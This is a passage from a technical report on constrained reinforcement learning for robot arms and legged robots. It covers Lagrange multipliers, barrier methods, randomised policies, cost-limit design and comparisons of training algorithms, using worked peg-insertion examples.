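The policies available for training matter too. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual proofs combine Slater's condition with a set of policies that includes every Markov policy. A neural network can only approximate that set. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, the loss from this approximation is small if the approximation is good enough, but it has to be very close. If the network's action probabilities differ from the intended ones by a total of ε in each state, the two occupancy measures can differ by as much as ε/(1 − γ). At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, half the largest possible difference, so it guarantees very little.

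Uncertainty about the robot's physics can also create a duality gap. A designer may want the limit to hold at the worst friction value within some range, and may also judge the reward by its worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of such a problem with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. With one friction value, any mixture of policies has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state, but with several values, a policy that matches the mixture at one may not match it at another. The lowest upper bound on the reward can then exceed what the robot can achieve within the limit, and the Lagrange multiplier no longer measures exactly how much the limit reduces the reward.

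### Why the best policy may be random

If the peg robot has to use the same insertion in every episode, only the slow one meets the limit of 2, and the robot earns 6 points. It earns 7 if it chooses the insertion at random. In an ordinary Markov decision process, random choice can't beat every deterministic policy, because some deterministic policy is always among the best.

Beutler and Ross show that in a problem with finitely many states and one limit on a long-run average, the best policy is either deterministic or a mix of two deterministic policies, with a biased coin toss choosing between them at each time step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that multiple constraints may require random policies, but the peg example requires one with a single constraint. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run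 averages, the policy never has to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a related result for discounted costs, in which the number of constraints limits how much randomising is needed along any one trajectory. The peg robot needs one random choice, at the start of the episode.

The correct penalty weight λ determines which insertions to combine, but not in what proportions. At λ = 0.49, the fast insertion scores 6.08 and the slow one scores 6, so a robot that maximises reward minus λU always inserts fast and has eight unsafe steps per episode. At λ = 0.51, the fast insertion scores 5.92, and the robot never uses it. At exactly 0.5, every mix of the two scores 6, including the mixes that break the limit.

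Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a starker example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. The multipliers act as bonuses for visiting the two regions. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, the most that the layout permits. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every place gives the same reward and every policy is optimal, including the one that solves the constrained problem, which chooses at random between its two available moves. They prove that every solution of the constrained problem is optimal for the right multipliers, but other policies may be optimal for those multipliers too.

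Designers often dislike random behaviour, for good reasons. The 2020 blog post warns that it makes decisions harder to explain and account for, and mentions autonomous driving. But the post also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast on every large case. The proof turns the classic puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once into a CMDP. The limits fix the discounted number of returns to the starting point at the value a complete round trip would give, so a deterministic policy meets them only if it solves the puzzle. If random policies are allowed, the same check is a linear programme.

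Removing the randomness after training is also risky. Suppose the limit is d = 5, so the best policy inserts fast in 62.5% of episodes. If someone then programs the robot to always take the more likely option, it inserts fast every time and has eight unsafe steps per episode, which exceeds the limit.

Many robot policies can't represent the right mix of actions because they output a bell-shaped distribution around one preferred action. A 25% chance of a fast approach and a 75% chance of a slow one requires a distribution with two peaks. A single bell curve between those peaks would mostly produce medium speeds, which may work worse than either.

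Instead of flipping a coin, the robot can insert fast in every fourth episode, which gives the same average reward and cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues produce such switching automatically by letting λ keep changing while the trained robot works and giving the policy its current value as an input. Suppose λ rises by 0.05 for each unsafe step above two in an episode and falls by 0.05 for each step below two. At λ = 0.45, the robot inserts fast, and its six excess steps raise λ to 0.75. Three slow insertions lower it to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, and then the robot inserts fast again. In effect, λ tracks how far the robot has exceeded the limit so far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include Slater's condition, that the long-run average meets the limit with certainty, though one episode in four in this example still contains eight unsafe steps.

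### When one route is enough

Suppose the peg robot has a third option, a careful route that earns 8.5 points with two unsafe steps. This route meets the limit of 2 exactly and earns more than the 7 points of the random mix, so the robot can use it every time. It is also easy to find by subtracting a penalty λ for each unsafe step. At λ = 0.5, the careful route scores 7.5 and the other two score 6. It remains the best of the three for any λ between 0.25 and 1.25, so small errors in λ no longer change the robot's behaviour.

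This works only if the intermediate route is good enough. If the careful route earned only 6.8 points, a mix of the fast and slow routes would beat it, and no penalty would make it the best choice. The same was true of the moderate policy in the report's first penalty example.

When the careful route scores 8.5 points, the graph of P has a corner at d = 2, so tightening the limit changes P by a different amount than loosening it. Tightening the limit to 1 lowers P by 1.25 points, because the robot then has to use the slow insertion half the time. Loosening it to 3 raises P by only 0.25 points. At either new limit, the best policy again chooses randomly between routes, because no single route uses exactly one or three unsafe steps.

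A high multiplier means that reducing a cost further would sacrifice a lot of reward. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it less precisely, as a sign that the policy sacrifices a lot of reward to reduce the cost. At the corner, the whole reduction from eight unsafe steps to two lowers the reward by only 1.5 points, but removing one more unsafe step would lower it by another 1.25.

Real robots can often adjust a speed or a force continuously, so there is a suitable policy for every limit. Suppose the best reward at an average of c unsafe steps is 6 + c − c²/16, which again rises from 6 at c = 0 to 10 at c = 8. With a penalty of λ per unsafe step, the best policy averages c = 8(1 − λ) unsafe steps. A limit of 2 corresponds to λ = 0.75, and if the penalty falls to 0.70, the average rises to 2.4. In the example with two insertions, an equally small drop in the penalty could change the average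 from zero to eight.

Randomness in the robot's surroundings can also replace a coin flip. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove that when no single starting state or next state has a positive probability, every random policy can be matched by a deterministic one with the same expected reward and costs. For example, if the peg's sideways offset at the start is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 millimetre, the robot could insert fast whenever the offset is below 0.25 millimetres. It would then insert fast in 25% of episodes, and would probably do better than if it flipped a coin, since a well-aligned peg needs less force.

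The condition suits a real robot whose motors and parts vary slightly. A deterministic simulator does not meet it, because each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. The theorem guarantees only that a deterministic policy exists, and that policy may depend on differences too small for the robot's sensors to detect.

### How the robot spends its allowance

A robot with the right price accepts an unsafe step only when the gain in reward, now and later, is at least λ. Three possible uses of the allowance, again with invented numbers, show how this works:

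| Use of the allowance | Reward gained | Unsafe steps | Gain per unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing hard to free a jammed peg | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Inserting fast instead of slowly | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Moving the elbow straight past the table edge | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Suppose the peg jams in 10% of episodes and the limit is an average of 2 unsafe steps per episode. Freeing every jammed peg uses an average of 0.2 unsafe steps per episode. The remaining 1.8 go to the next best use, fast insertion, and are enough for 22.5% of episodes. The penalty per unsafe step is 0.5 points, which is what the robot gains per unsafe step from fast insertion, the use that the limit allows only in part. Moving the elbow past the table edge takes three unsafe steps, which would add a penalty of 1.5 points and save 1 point, so the elbow always makes a detour. If the penalty were 0.2 points per step, the three steps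 would add only 0.6, and the elbow would take the straight path.

The robot's violations are therefore brief and concentrated where force helps most, such as during a jam. This is efficient, but force may also be highest during a jam. Because a binary indicator does not measure severity, the best policy could use its permitted violations on the most damaging contacts.

Contact speed is often the easiest thing to change. In a simple model, an arm with effective mass m that hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v produces a peak force of v√(mk). With 2 kilograms and 20 newtons per millimetre, an approach at 100 millimetres per second peaks at 20 N, and one at 50 millimetres per second peaks at 10 N, just within the limit. The robot only has to slow down near the surface. Halving its speed from 100 millimetres per second over the last five millimetres adds a twentieth of a second, which is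 less than one time step at 15 commands a second. A policy whose observations include the distance to the surface will tend to move quickly through free space and brake before contact.

When the limit is binding, the best policy uses the whole allowance, so better hardware may not make the robot safer. In the example of the two insertions, if a softer gripper reduces the fast one from eight unsafe steps to four, the robot can use it in half of the episodes. Its reward rises from 7 to 8, but it still averages two unsafe steps per episode, so the entire improvement goes into speed. A designer who wants some of it to go into safety has to lower the limit when installing the gripper.

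With a fixed penalty, the effect of the new, softer gripper on unsafe steps would be hard to predict. At w = 0.4, the robot inserts fast with either gripper, so the new one halves its unsafe steps from eight to four. At w = 0.6, the robot inserts slowly with the old gripper but fast with the new one, so its unsafe steps rise from zero to four.

### One shared limit or several

With several failures, the designer can limit their union or give each failure its own limit. Two inequalities connect these choices. At any time step, the union U is at least as large as each indicator uᵢ, because one failure is enough to make the step unsafe. It is no larger than their sum, because every unsafe step has at least one failure. Adding up over time and averaging over episodes preserves both relations:

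max E[uᵢ] ≤ E[U] ≤ E[u₁] + E[u₂] + … + E[uₙ],

where E stands for the expected total per episode. The left side equals the middle if the other failures occur only during the most common one. The right side equals the middle if no two failures ever coincide.

A shared limit of 2 on the union of all failures also keeps each type of failure at or below 2. With two types of failure, separate limits of 1 also keep the union at or below 2, but they are stricter than the shared limit because they restrict how the robot divides its allowance between the two.

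Suppose route A earns 9 points with four force violations, route B earns 7 with four joint violations, and route C earns 5 with none. The best mixes are:

| Limits | Use of A, B and C | Reward | Force violations | Joint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit of 2 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate limits of 1 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 6.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate limits of 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 8 | 2 | 2 |

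Under the shared limit, the best policy uses the whole allowance on force violations, because each one gains 1 point over route C, while a joint violation gains only 0.5. With separate limits of 1, the best policy has one violation of each kind and scores half a point less. The total is still two unsafe steps, so this is safer only if two force violations do more harm than one of each kind. Separate limits of 2 give the highest score but double the total to four unsafe steps. Someone splitting a shared limit can easily make this mistake by copying the old number to each part.

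A shared limit has one penalty (its Lagrange multiplier), which is 1 point per unsafe step here. Separate limits of 1 have two penalties, 1 point per unsafe step for force and 0.5 for the joint. If the team could fit a stronger part or a joint with more travel, loosening the force limit would be worth twice as much as loosening the joint limit by the same amount. After subtracting these two penalties, all three routes score 5, so the best policy can mix all of them.

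Separate limits can also conflict. Without route C, every episode has four violations of one kind or the other, so a policy can meet a limit of 1 on force or a limit of 1 on the joint, but not both. The shared limit of 2 would also be infeasible, but the conflict between separate limits is harder to notice in advance because each looks reasonable by itself.

Penalty weights are much harder to choose by hand for several requirements than for one. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated character in a video-game setting. It had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding forbidden ground 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement and trained a policy for every combination. With the marker requirement alone,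 all seven policies met it. With two requirements, two of the 49 policies met both and also did the main task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid might have included a few that worked, but each combination requires a full training run.

A shared limit makes sense when every unsafe step has about the same consequence, such as triggering a protective stop. It also suits groups of similar failures that often overlap, such as any of a legged robot's 12 joints nearing the end of its range. The robot can then use its permitted unsafe steps wherever they help most, and training has only one penalty weight to adjust.

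Failures that harm different things, or that differ greatly in severity, need separate limits. Under a shared limit of 2, a robot could strike the table with its elbow for two time steps in every episode, even if the designer would tolerate only one such step in a hundred episodes. A quantity with an outside requirement, such as a force threshold from a standard or a motor's rating, also needs its own limit so that a test can check it directly. However, separate limits prevent unused allowance for one failure from being used for another. If route B became unavailable, separate limits of 1 would leave the joint allowance unused and reduce the reward to 6, while the shared limit would still give 7.

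The two designs can be combined. With a shared limit of 2 and an additional limit of 1.5 on force, the best policy takes route A 37.5% of the time, route B 12.5% and route C 50%. It averages 6.75 points, 1.5 force violations and 0.5 joint violations per episode.

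## Training with multipliers and barriers

A linear programme finds the best policy exactly, but only if someone can list every state. For a real robot arm, a training algorithm has to improve a neural network from samples while also finding the right multiplier λ. A common baseline, *PPO-Lagrangian*, combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a λ that changes during training.

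### One training iteration

Each iteration begins with a batch of episodes, usually in simulation. At every time step, the software stores the observation, the action, the reward and the value of U.

It then fits two networks to these records. One predicts future reward. The other, the *cost critic*, predicts the discounted number of unsafe steps still to come:

V_C(s) ≈ E[Uₜ + γUₜ₊₁ + γ²Uₜ₊₂ + …], starting from sₜ = s.

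The critics make it possible to judge single actions. The *cost advantage* compares what followed an action with what the critic had predicted:

A_C = Uₜ + γV_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ).

Suppose the peg rests on the rim and the critic predicts 0.5 unsafe steps. The robot pushes hard, the force exceeds 10 N, and the peg jams in a position where the critic predicts another 1.2 unsafe steps. With γ = 0.99, the cost advantage is 1 + 1.19 − 0.5 = 1.69. A gentle push that leads to a prediction of 0.3 has a cost advantage of −0.20. Most software averages such estimates over several look-ahead lengths to reduce noise.

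The policy update makes an action more likely if its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage is positive, and less likely if the difference is negative. If the hard push has a reward advantage of 1, the difference is +0.16 at λ = 0.5 and −0.27 at λ = 0.75, so the higher λ makes hard pushes rarer. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 30%, in one update.

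Finally, the software compares the batch's average cost Ĉ with the limit and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the cost is too high and falls when there is slack. After training, the robot normally needs only the policy, so the critics and λ stay behind.

### How a 0/1 signal trains a policy

A binary indicator has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would make it useless to a method that differentiates U. Policy updates avoid the problem by differentiating the probability of the action instead:

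slope of C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × (slope of log π(aₜ | sₜ)) × A_C(sₜ, aₜ)].

U appears only as a number inside A_C. If a hard push is unsafe 20% of the time and a gentle push never is, a robot that pushes hard with probability p has an expected cost of 0.2p. The expected cost changes smoothly with p, even though the cost of each push is either 0 or 1.

This works only if the policy samples both safe and unsafe pushes. If every action it samples is unsafe, the cost advantages are all about zero and the update contains no information about how to be safer. A robot that always strikes a fixture at around 200 N may therefore need a graded margin at first.

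Rare failures cause a different problem. If a fraction p of episodes contains a failure, the estimate of p from n episodes has a typical relative error of √((1 − p)/(pn)):

| True failure probability | Typical error with 100 episodes | Episodes needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 900 |
| 1% | 99% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 316% | 99,900 |

For the peg, 99,900 episodes are about 15 million time steps, five times the whole training run of Brown and colleagues.

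The cost critic carries information from one batch to the next. Once it has learned to associate high forces with later failures, a push that raises the force gets a positive cost advantage even if nothing breaks. But a critic trained on only a few failures may predict nearly zero cost everywhere.

Many implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation. If one step in 1,000 has a cost advantage of 1 and the rest have 0, the 1 becomes about 32, so a single accident can dominate an update. The simplest remedy is a larger batch. A lower training threshold also helps because it counts near misses, which are more common than failures.

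### Why the multiplier overshoots

The price λ depends on past costs, and the policy needs time to respond to a new price. Together, these two delays produce oscillation.

In the earlier example with adjustable speed, the best reward at an average of c unsafe steps was 6 + c − c²/16, and the correct multiplier λ for a limit of 2 was 0.75. Suppose training starts with λ = 0 and eight unsafe steps per episode, the step size η is 0.05, and each iteration moves the policy a tenth of the way towards the best policy for the current λ.

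| Iteration | λ | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 2.34 | 1.9 |
| 38 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 54 | 0.62 | 3.1 |

The multiplier passes 0.75 by the third iteration, when the robot still averages more than seven unsafe steps, and it keeps rising until that average falls to the limit. By then the multiplier is three times too high. It comes down only over a long period in which the robot is too cautious, and then the average goes back over the limit. Stopping training at iteration 38 produces an overly cautious robot that earns 6.2 points instead of 7.75, while stopping at iteration 54 produces one that exceeds the limit by more than half.

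A step size ten times smaller nearly removes the oscillation, but the cost then takes 47 iterations instead of 14 to come within half an unsafe step of the limit.

Another remedy borrows the *PID controller* from control engineering. The multiplier then depends on the current excess and on how fast the cost is changing, as well as on the accumulated excess. The current-excess term drops to zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on the easiest versions of the CRAX tasks, PID multipliers led to less violation during training than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either method exceeded the limit.

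### Several multipliers at once

Roy and colleagues searched over fixed penalties, but the search failed when there were three requirements, so they used multipliers instead. They trained their video-game characters with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience.

Roy and colleagues made every cost a binary indicator and compared its undiscounted average over a batch with the limit. A limit of 0.01 on touching forbidden ground therefore allows the agent to touch it in at most 1% of time steps, with early and late steps counted equally. The cost critics still discount future costs because this makes training more stable. As a result, the quantity used to set the multiplier differs slightly from the one used to train the policy.

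An unbounded multiplier can ruin training when a requirement takes a long time to learn. In one experiment, a character was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and the requirement was relaxed after 7.5 million steps. Ordinary multipliers kept growing, the critic's errors grew sharply and performance collapsed.

Their remedy was to make the weights add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

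where training adjusts the numbers zₖ, a₀ is a fixed reference value and the reward gets the remaining weight λ₀. The price of a cost relative to the reward is λₖ/λ₀ = exp(zₖ − a₀), so it can still become very high, but the size of the policy updates stays bounded. In the same test, training remained stable.

With many constraints, though, the task gets little weight. The reward keeps 12% of the weight if one zₖ is 2 above a₀, and 2.6% if five are. The characters could do the task under each of five requirements separately, but under all five they settled on a trivial behaviour that met every requirement and ignored the goal.

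Roy and colleagues then added a success constraint, which required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. If it failed too often, the success multiplier rose, and the reward was weighted by either its own weight λ₀ or the success multiplier, whichever was larger. They call this a *bootstrap constraint*. With it, the character met all five requirements and reached the goal, and it learned faster than with an ordinary success constraint. The method also worked with four requirements on a much larger map, where training took up to 50 million steps.

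The comparison with fixed penalties somewhat favours the multipliers, because the five-requirement characters trained for 10 million steps, while each of the 49 policies in the two-requirement penalty search trained for only 3 million. Even so, one run of 10 million steps requires far less training than the 147 million steps of the whole search. It is less certain whether the same holds for robots, since none of the tests involved hardware.

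### A barrier instead of a multiplier

*Interior-point policy optimisation* (IPO) has no multiplier to update. It adds a term to the objective that falls without bound as a cost approaches its limit:

maximise J(π) + Σₖ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π)) / t,

where t is a positive number that the designer chooses. Differentiating the logarithm gives the price of one more unit of cost:

price = 1 / (t(d − C)).

With t = 100, the weight on the cost is 0.005 when the cost is 2 below its limit and 0.2 when it is 0.05 below. The weight depends only on the current cost, so no excess builds up that must later be reduced.

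The policy settles where the barrier's added penalty for another unsafe step equals the reward gained from that step. In the example with adjustable speed, this point is 0.013 below the limit at t = 100 and 0.13 below it at t = 10. The dual function g(λ) gives a general bound on the lost reward. At the barrier's solution, each constraint adds λₖ(dₖ − Cₖ) = 1/t to the Lagrangian, so with K constraints the best feasible reward is at most K/t higher than the barrier's. With eleven constraints at t = 100, the barrier lowers the reward by at most 0.11 points.

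The difficulty is getting started. The logarithm of a negative number does not exist, and an untrained robot violates nearly everything. Kim and colleagues solve this by moving the limit before each update:

current limit = max(d, C + αd),

with α = 0.02. If d = 2.5 and a new policy has a cost of 50, the current limit is 50.05, and the price is 1/(100 × 0.05) = 0.2. As the cost falls, the limit follows it down until it reaches 2.5. (Their formula needs the absolute value of d for foot clearance, which they express as a negative cost with a negative limit. Otherwise the moving limit would lie below the current cost.)

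As a side effect of this adjustment, the penalty at the start of each update is always 1/(tαd) while the cost is above its limit. If an unsafe step earns more reward than that, the policy's cost never falls to the limit. Results from Kim and colleagues fit this explanation. Making either t or α ten times larger reduces the penalty tenfold, and in both cases the policy clearly violated one constraint. The robot's body moved in uncommanded directions at an average of 0.45 in one case and 0.44 in the other, against a limit of 0.35. That constraint has the largest d and hence the smallest penalty.

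With t = 10, their robot stayed far inside its limits but followed speed commands less well. With a very small α, each update could change the policy only slightly. Setting t = 100 and α = 0.02 worked for every robot they tried, partly because their software rescales all advantages to a common size first.

### Eleven constraints on legged robots

Kim and colleagues used this method with eleven constraints. Six limit how often joint angles, speeds or torques go out of range, the body makes unwanted contact, its height or tilt is bad, or the feet fall out of step with the planned gait. The other five limit the averages of uncommanded body motion, foot slip, foot clearance, foot height and left-right asymmetry. Only three reward terms remain, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions.

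Eleven separate cost critics would be slow to train, so one network predicts all the costs from shared internal layers. In a test with ten constraints, this *multi-head* critic had 0.1 million parameters instead of 1 million and took 0.23 seconds per iteration instead of 0.56. Its prediction error was about 8% higher, but the trained policy earned a similar reward.

In simulation, all seven robots, which weighed between 11 and 135 kilograms, met all their limits after 1.6 billion time steps. Kim and colleagues adjusted only one reward coefficient between robots, the one for torque. Training the teacher policy took about a day on one consumer graphics card.

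Raibo's joint-angle, speed and torque costs in simulation were 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001. Over 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real robot had lower joint-angle and speed costs and a slightly higher torque cost (0.002), though the outdoor routes differed from the simulated terrain.

Kim and colleagues compared their barrier with P3O (penalised proximal policy optimisation), which penalises only the part of a cost above its limit:

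maximise J(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d).

In the example with adjustable speed, κ = 1 gives a best policy with exactly two unsafe steps. Each unsafe step adds 0.75 to the reward, but steps beyond the limit of two also incur a penalty of 1, which outweighs the gain. With κ = 0.5, the penalty is smaller than the gain, and the robot averages four unsafe steps. P3O therefore needs a κ above the optimal multiplier, here 0.75, but κ doesn't have to equal it.

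| Constraint | Limit | Barrier | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Feet out of step | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Uncommanded body motion | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Left-right asymmetry | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

As expected, P3O ended at the limit for several constraints. The barrier policy also scored slightly higher at crossing rough terrain, with 0.81 against 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is small compared with the spread in the results, and the barrier method's developers ran the test themselves, on one robot.

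Their clearest evidence for constraints is that the designer needed fewer rounds of tuning. Starting from a simple walking task, they wanted to remove body contact, reduce foot slip and get a trotting gait. With penalties, this took nine rounds of training and adjustment, because coefficients of 1 had almost no effect and the useful ones were between 1,000 and 10,000. With constraints, it took three rounds, one for each requirement.

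### A task made only of constraints

If multipliers can balance several requirements automatically, the reward may be unnecessary. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by setting the reward to zero and training a robot, Tachyon 3, to stand up from arbitrary poses. Tachyon 3 has six telescopic legs, most of which end in driven wheels. The constraints required it to end in the right pose with its body level, and not to fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second.

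The multipliers then act as reward weights that change during training. (The printed objective maximises over the multipliers, but the algorithm correctly lowers one when its constraint has slack.) Falling, body contact and fast leg swings all had a limit of zero, which never leaves any slack, so their multipliers could only rise or stay constant. Consistent with this, Ishihara and colleagues saw the weight on falling rise early and level off once the robot stopped falling, while the weights on body contact and leg swings kept climbing. The constraint on being level had a small tolerance, and its weight rose and later fell.

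In simulation, the fastest leg movement averaged 8.9 radians per second in one version without the swing constraint. With all five kinds of constraint, it averaged 1.7, and the final tilt was below 0.1 degrees. The body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero.

None of five hand-written rewards produced the standing pose, though Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that no reward could. On the real robot, the policy succeeded from all 19 starting poses tested. By the formula for trials without a failure, this result is compatible with a failure probability of up to 15%.

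PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the task, and so did CaT, Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, which shrinks future rewards after a violation. SAC with multipliers succeeded, and it learned faster when its critic predicted the distribution of future returns rather than their average. PPO-Lagrangian and CaT may have failed because several constraints applied only at the final time step. Both also failed to balance a simple pendulum when its constraint applied only at the end. Another possible reason is that training used a single simulated robot, while PPO usually relies on many in parallel. With 2,048 parallel simulations, Tomilin and colleagues found that neither PPO-Lagrangian nor SAC with multipliers consistently outperformed the other.

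The approach suits tasks with a clear finished state, but Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor fit for a goal such as walking as fast as possible.

### Comparing the methods

CRAX allows a broader comparison than any of these robot studies. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost was below 25 per episode:

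| Method | Safe, out of 24 | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PID multipliers | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| Sauté | 6 | 1 |

FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy. CRPO has no multiplier and alternates between improving the reward and reducing the cost. Sauté, the budget method of Sootla and colleagues, did poorly, and its result depends heavily on how fast the budget is discounted. With one discount setting the policy exceeded the limit, and with another it was safe but earned almost no reward.

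The safety counts exaggerate some differences between methods. PID multipliers exceeded the limit five times, but their average cost was never above 26.5, whereas plain PPO reached 1,153 on the easiest humanoid speed task. When the limit is binding, a method that works perfectly should end at the limit, so random variation alone puts it slightly over in about half of tests. Training with a limit of 24 would probably have made several methods look much safer.

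Tomilin and colleagues compared how much four methods violated the constraints during training. P3O earned high rewards but violated the constraints most on seven of the eight easiest tasks. Such violations hardly matter in simulation, but they would on hardware. CRAX does not include a barrier method, so it cannot be used to confirm the result of Kim and colleagues.

Ordinary training settings can matter more than the choice of method. On a block-pushing task, reducing PPO's permitted change per update from 30% to 10% raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PID multipliers and P3O from between 25 and 34 to just over 81. All three then beat FOCOPS, which had been ahead with 50. Scores also vary by chance, and the uncertainty was about 40% of the average score with three training runs per method and 22% with five. A robotics paper that compares two algorithms on one task with a few runs each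 is weak evidence about which is better.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it, as one would expect if the best reward is a concave function of the limit.

### Recent work on walking robots

Newer research looks more closely at how constraints interact. *LOCU* (2026) proposes a policy update for several constraints at once and tests it on simulated two-legged Cassie and four-legged Laikago robots. Three constraints cover balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts, and a harder variant adds hazards, speed and energy. The baselines include PPO with PID multipliers, and some of the tests deliberately use nearly redundant constraints.

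Redundant constraints make multipliers overshoot more. If wrist force and joint torque always exceed their limits together, two multipliers respond to the same event, and their sum rises twice as fast as a single multiplier would. A union of the two indicators avoids this because it needs only one multiplier.

*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) enforces constraints through a hierarchical optimisation, so engineers can use different constraint settings in training and on the deployed robot. By contrast, a policy trained with a multiplier has its limit built in, so changing the limit usually means retraining.

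Two-legged robots remain harder to train than four-legged ones. Kim and colleagues tested their policies on real four-legged robots, but the two-legged Atlas walked only in simulation. *ECO* (2026) has since used Lagrange multipliers to limit energy use and enforce a symmetric gait on a humanoid. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still describes constrained training for humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

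## Training by cutting off rewards or vetoing actions

Multipliers and barriers need at least one cost critic besides the reward critic, and multipliers tend to overshoot. A simpler approach cuts off future reward when the robot becomes unsafe. Another approach uses a critic to reject risky commands before the robot carries them out, which can also reduce failures during training.

### Ending the episode at the first failure

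In the simplest version, the episode ends as soon as U = 1, and the robot loses the reward it would still have earned. Suppose the peg robot earns 0.1 points at each of 150 time steps for keeping the peg aligned. If it breaks the peg at step 20, it loses the remaining 13 points, so failure reduces its total reward without anyone having to choose a penalty weight.

Cutting off rewards encourages unsafe behavior when the rewards are negative. Designers often subtract points for every time step to make a robot work faster. At −0.1 points per step, an untrained robot that can't yet insert the peg scores −15 in a full 150-step episode, but only −2 if it breaks the peg at step 20 and the rewards stop. It will then learn to break the peg as early as possible.

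Adding a constant to every reward, so that none is negative, fixes this. But if success also ends the episode, the robot can collect more reward by hovering beside the hole than by inserting the peg. The designer can avoid that by letting the episode run to its full length after an insertion and continuing to give the reward.

Alternatively, the designer can subtract a lump sum when the robot fails. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove that this can solve the original constrained problem when the robot's movements involve no randomness. The termination rule doesn't change the reward of a policy that respects the constraint, but a policy that violates it collects reward only until the violation and then loses the lump sum. A large enough lump sum therefore makes every violating policy worse than the best safe one.

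When outcomes are random, early termination penalizes risk but does not enforce a limit on it. If a hard push breaks the peg 2% of the time and the robot could still earn 10 points, the push loses 0.2 points on average, so the robot will push hard whenever it gains more than that. The penalty also shrinks as the episode runs out. At step 145, the robot in the first example has only 0.5 points left to lose.

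Sun and colleagues tested the method in simulated mazes with lava. The agent lost 0.1 points per step for up to 32 steps, and it lost 10 points for touching the lava, which was more than the 3.2 points it could save at most by ending an episode early. Their method succeeded in ten out of ten trials on an easy maze and eight out of ten on a hard one, while PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in three on the easy maze and one on the hard one.

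The learner needed help with exploration because an agent that stops at every violation explores only a small region around its starting point. Adding a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps helped it generalise to states it had not visited.

For tasks with a positive cost budget, one option is to set the budget to zero, so that the episode ends at the first cost. On a simulated driving task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than tracking the remaining budget. However, it must fail when the agent can reach the goal only by crossing a strip of forbidden ground. The peg task has the same problem if every insertion briefly requires more than 10 N of force, since the episode would always end before the peg went in.

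### Shrinking future reward instead of ending it

Early in training, a legged robot with dozens of constraints violates some of them at almost every time step. If it has 60 constraints and satisfies each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 5% of its time steps are free of violations. If any violation ends the episode, the robot hardly ever receives a reward that could help it learn to walk.

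CaT (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a termination probability δ between 0 and 1. Instead of the union of all violations, they use the largest scaled one:

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(eᵢ / sᵢ, 1).

Here eᵢ is the excess beyond threshold i (zero if there is none), sᵢ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is a cap the designer chooses.

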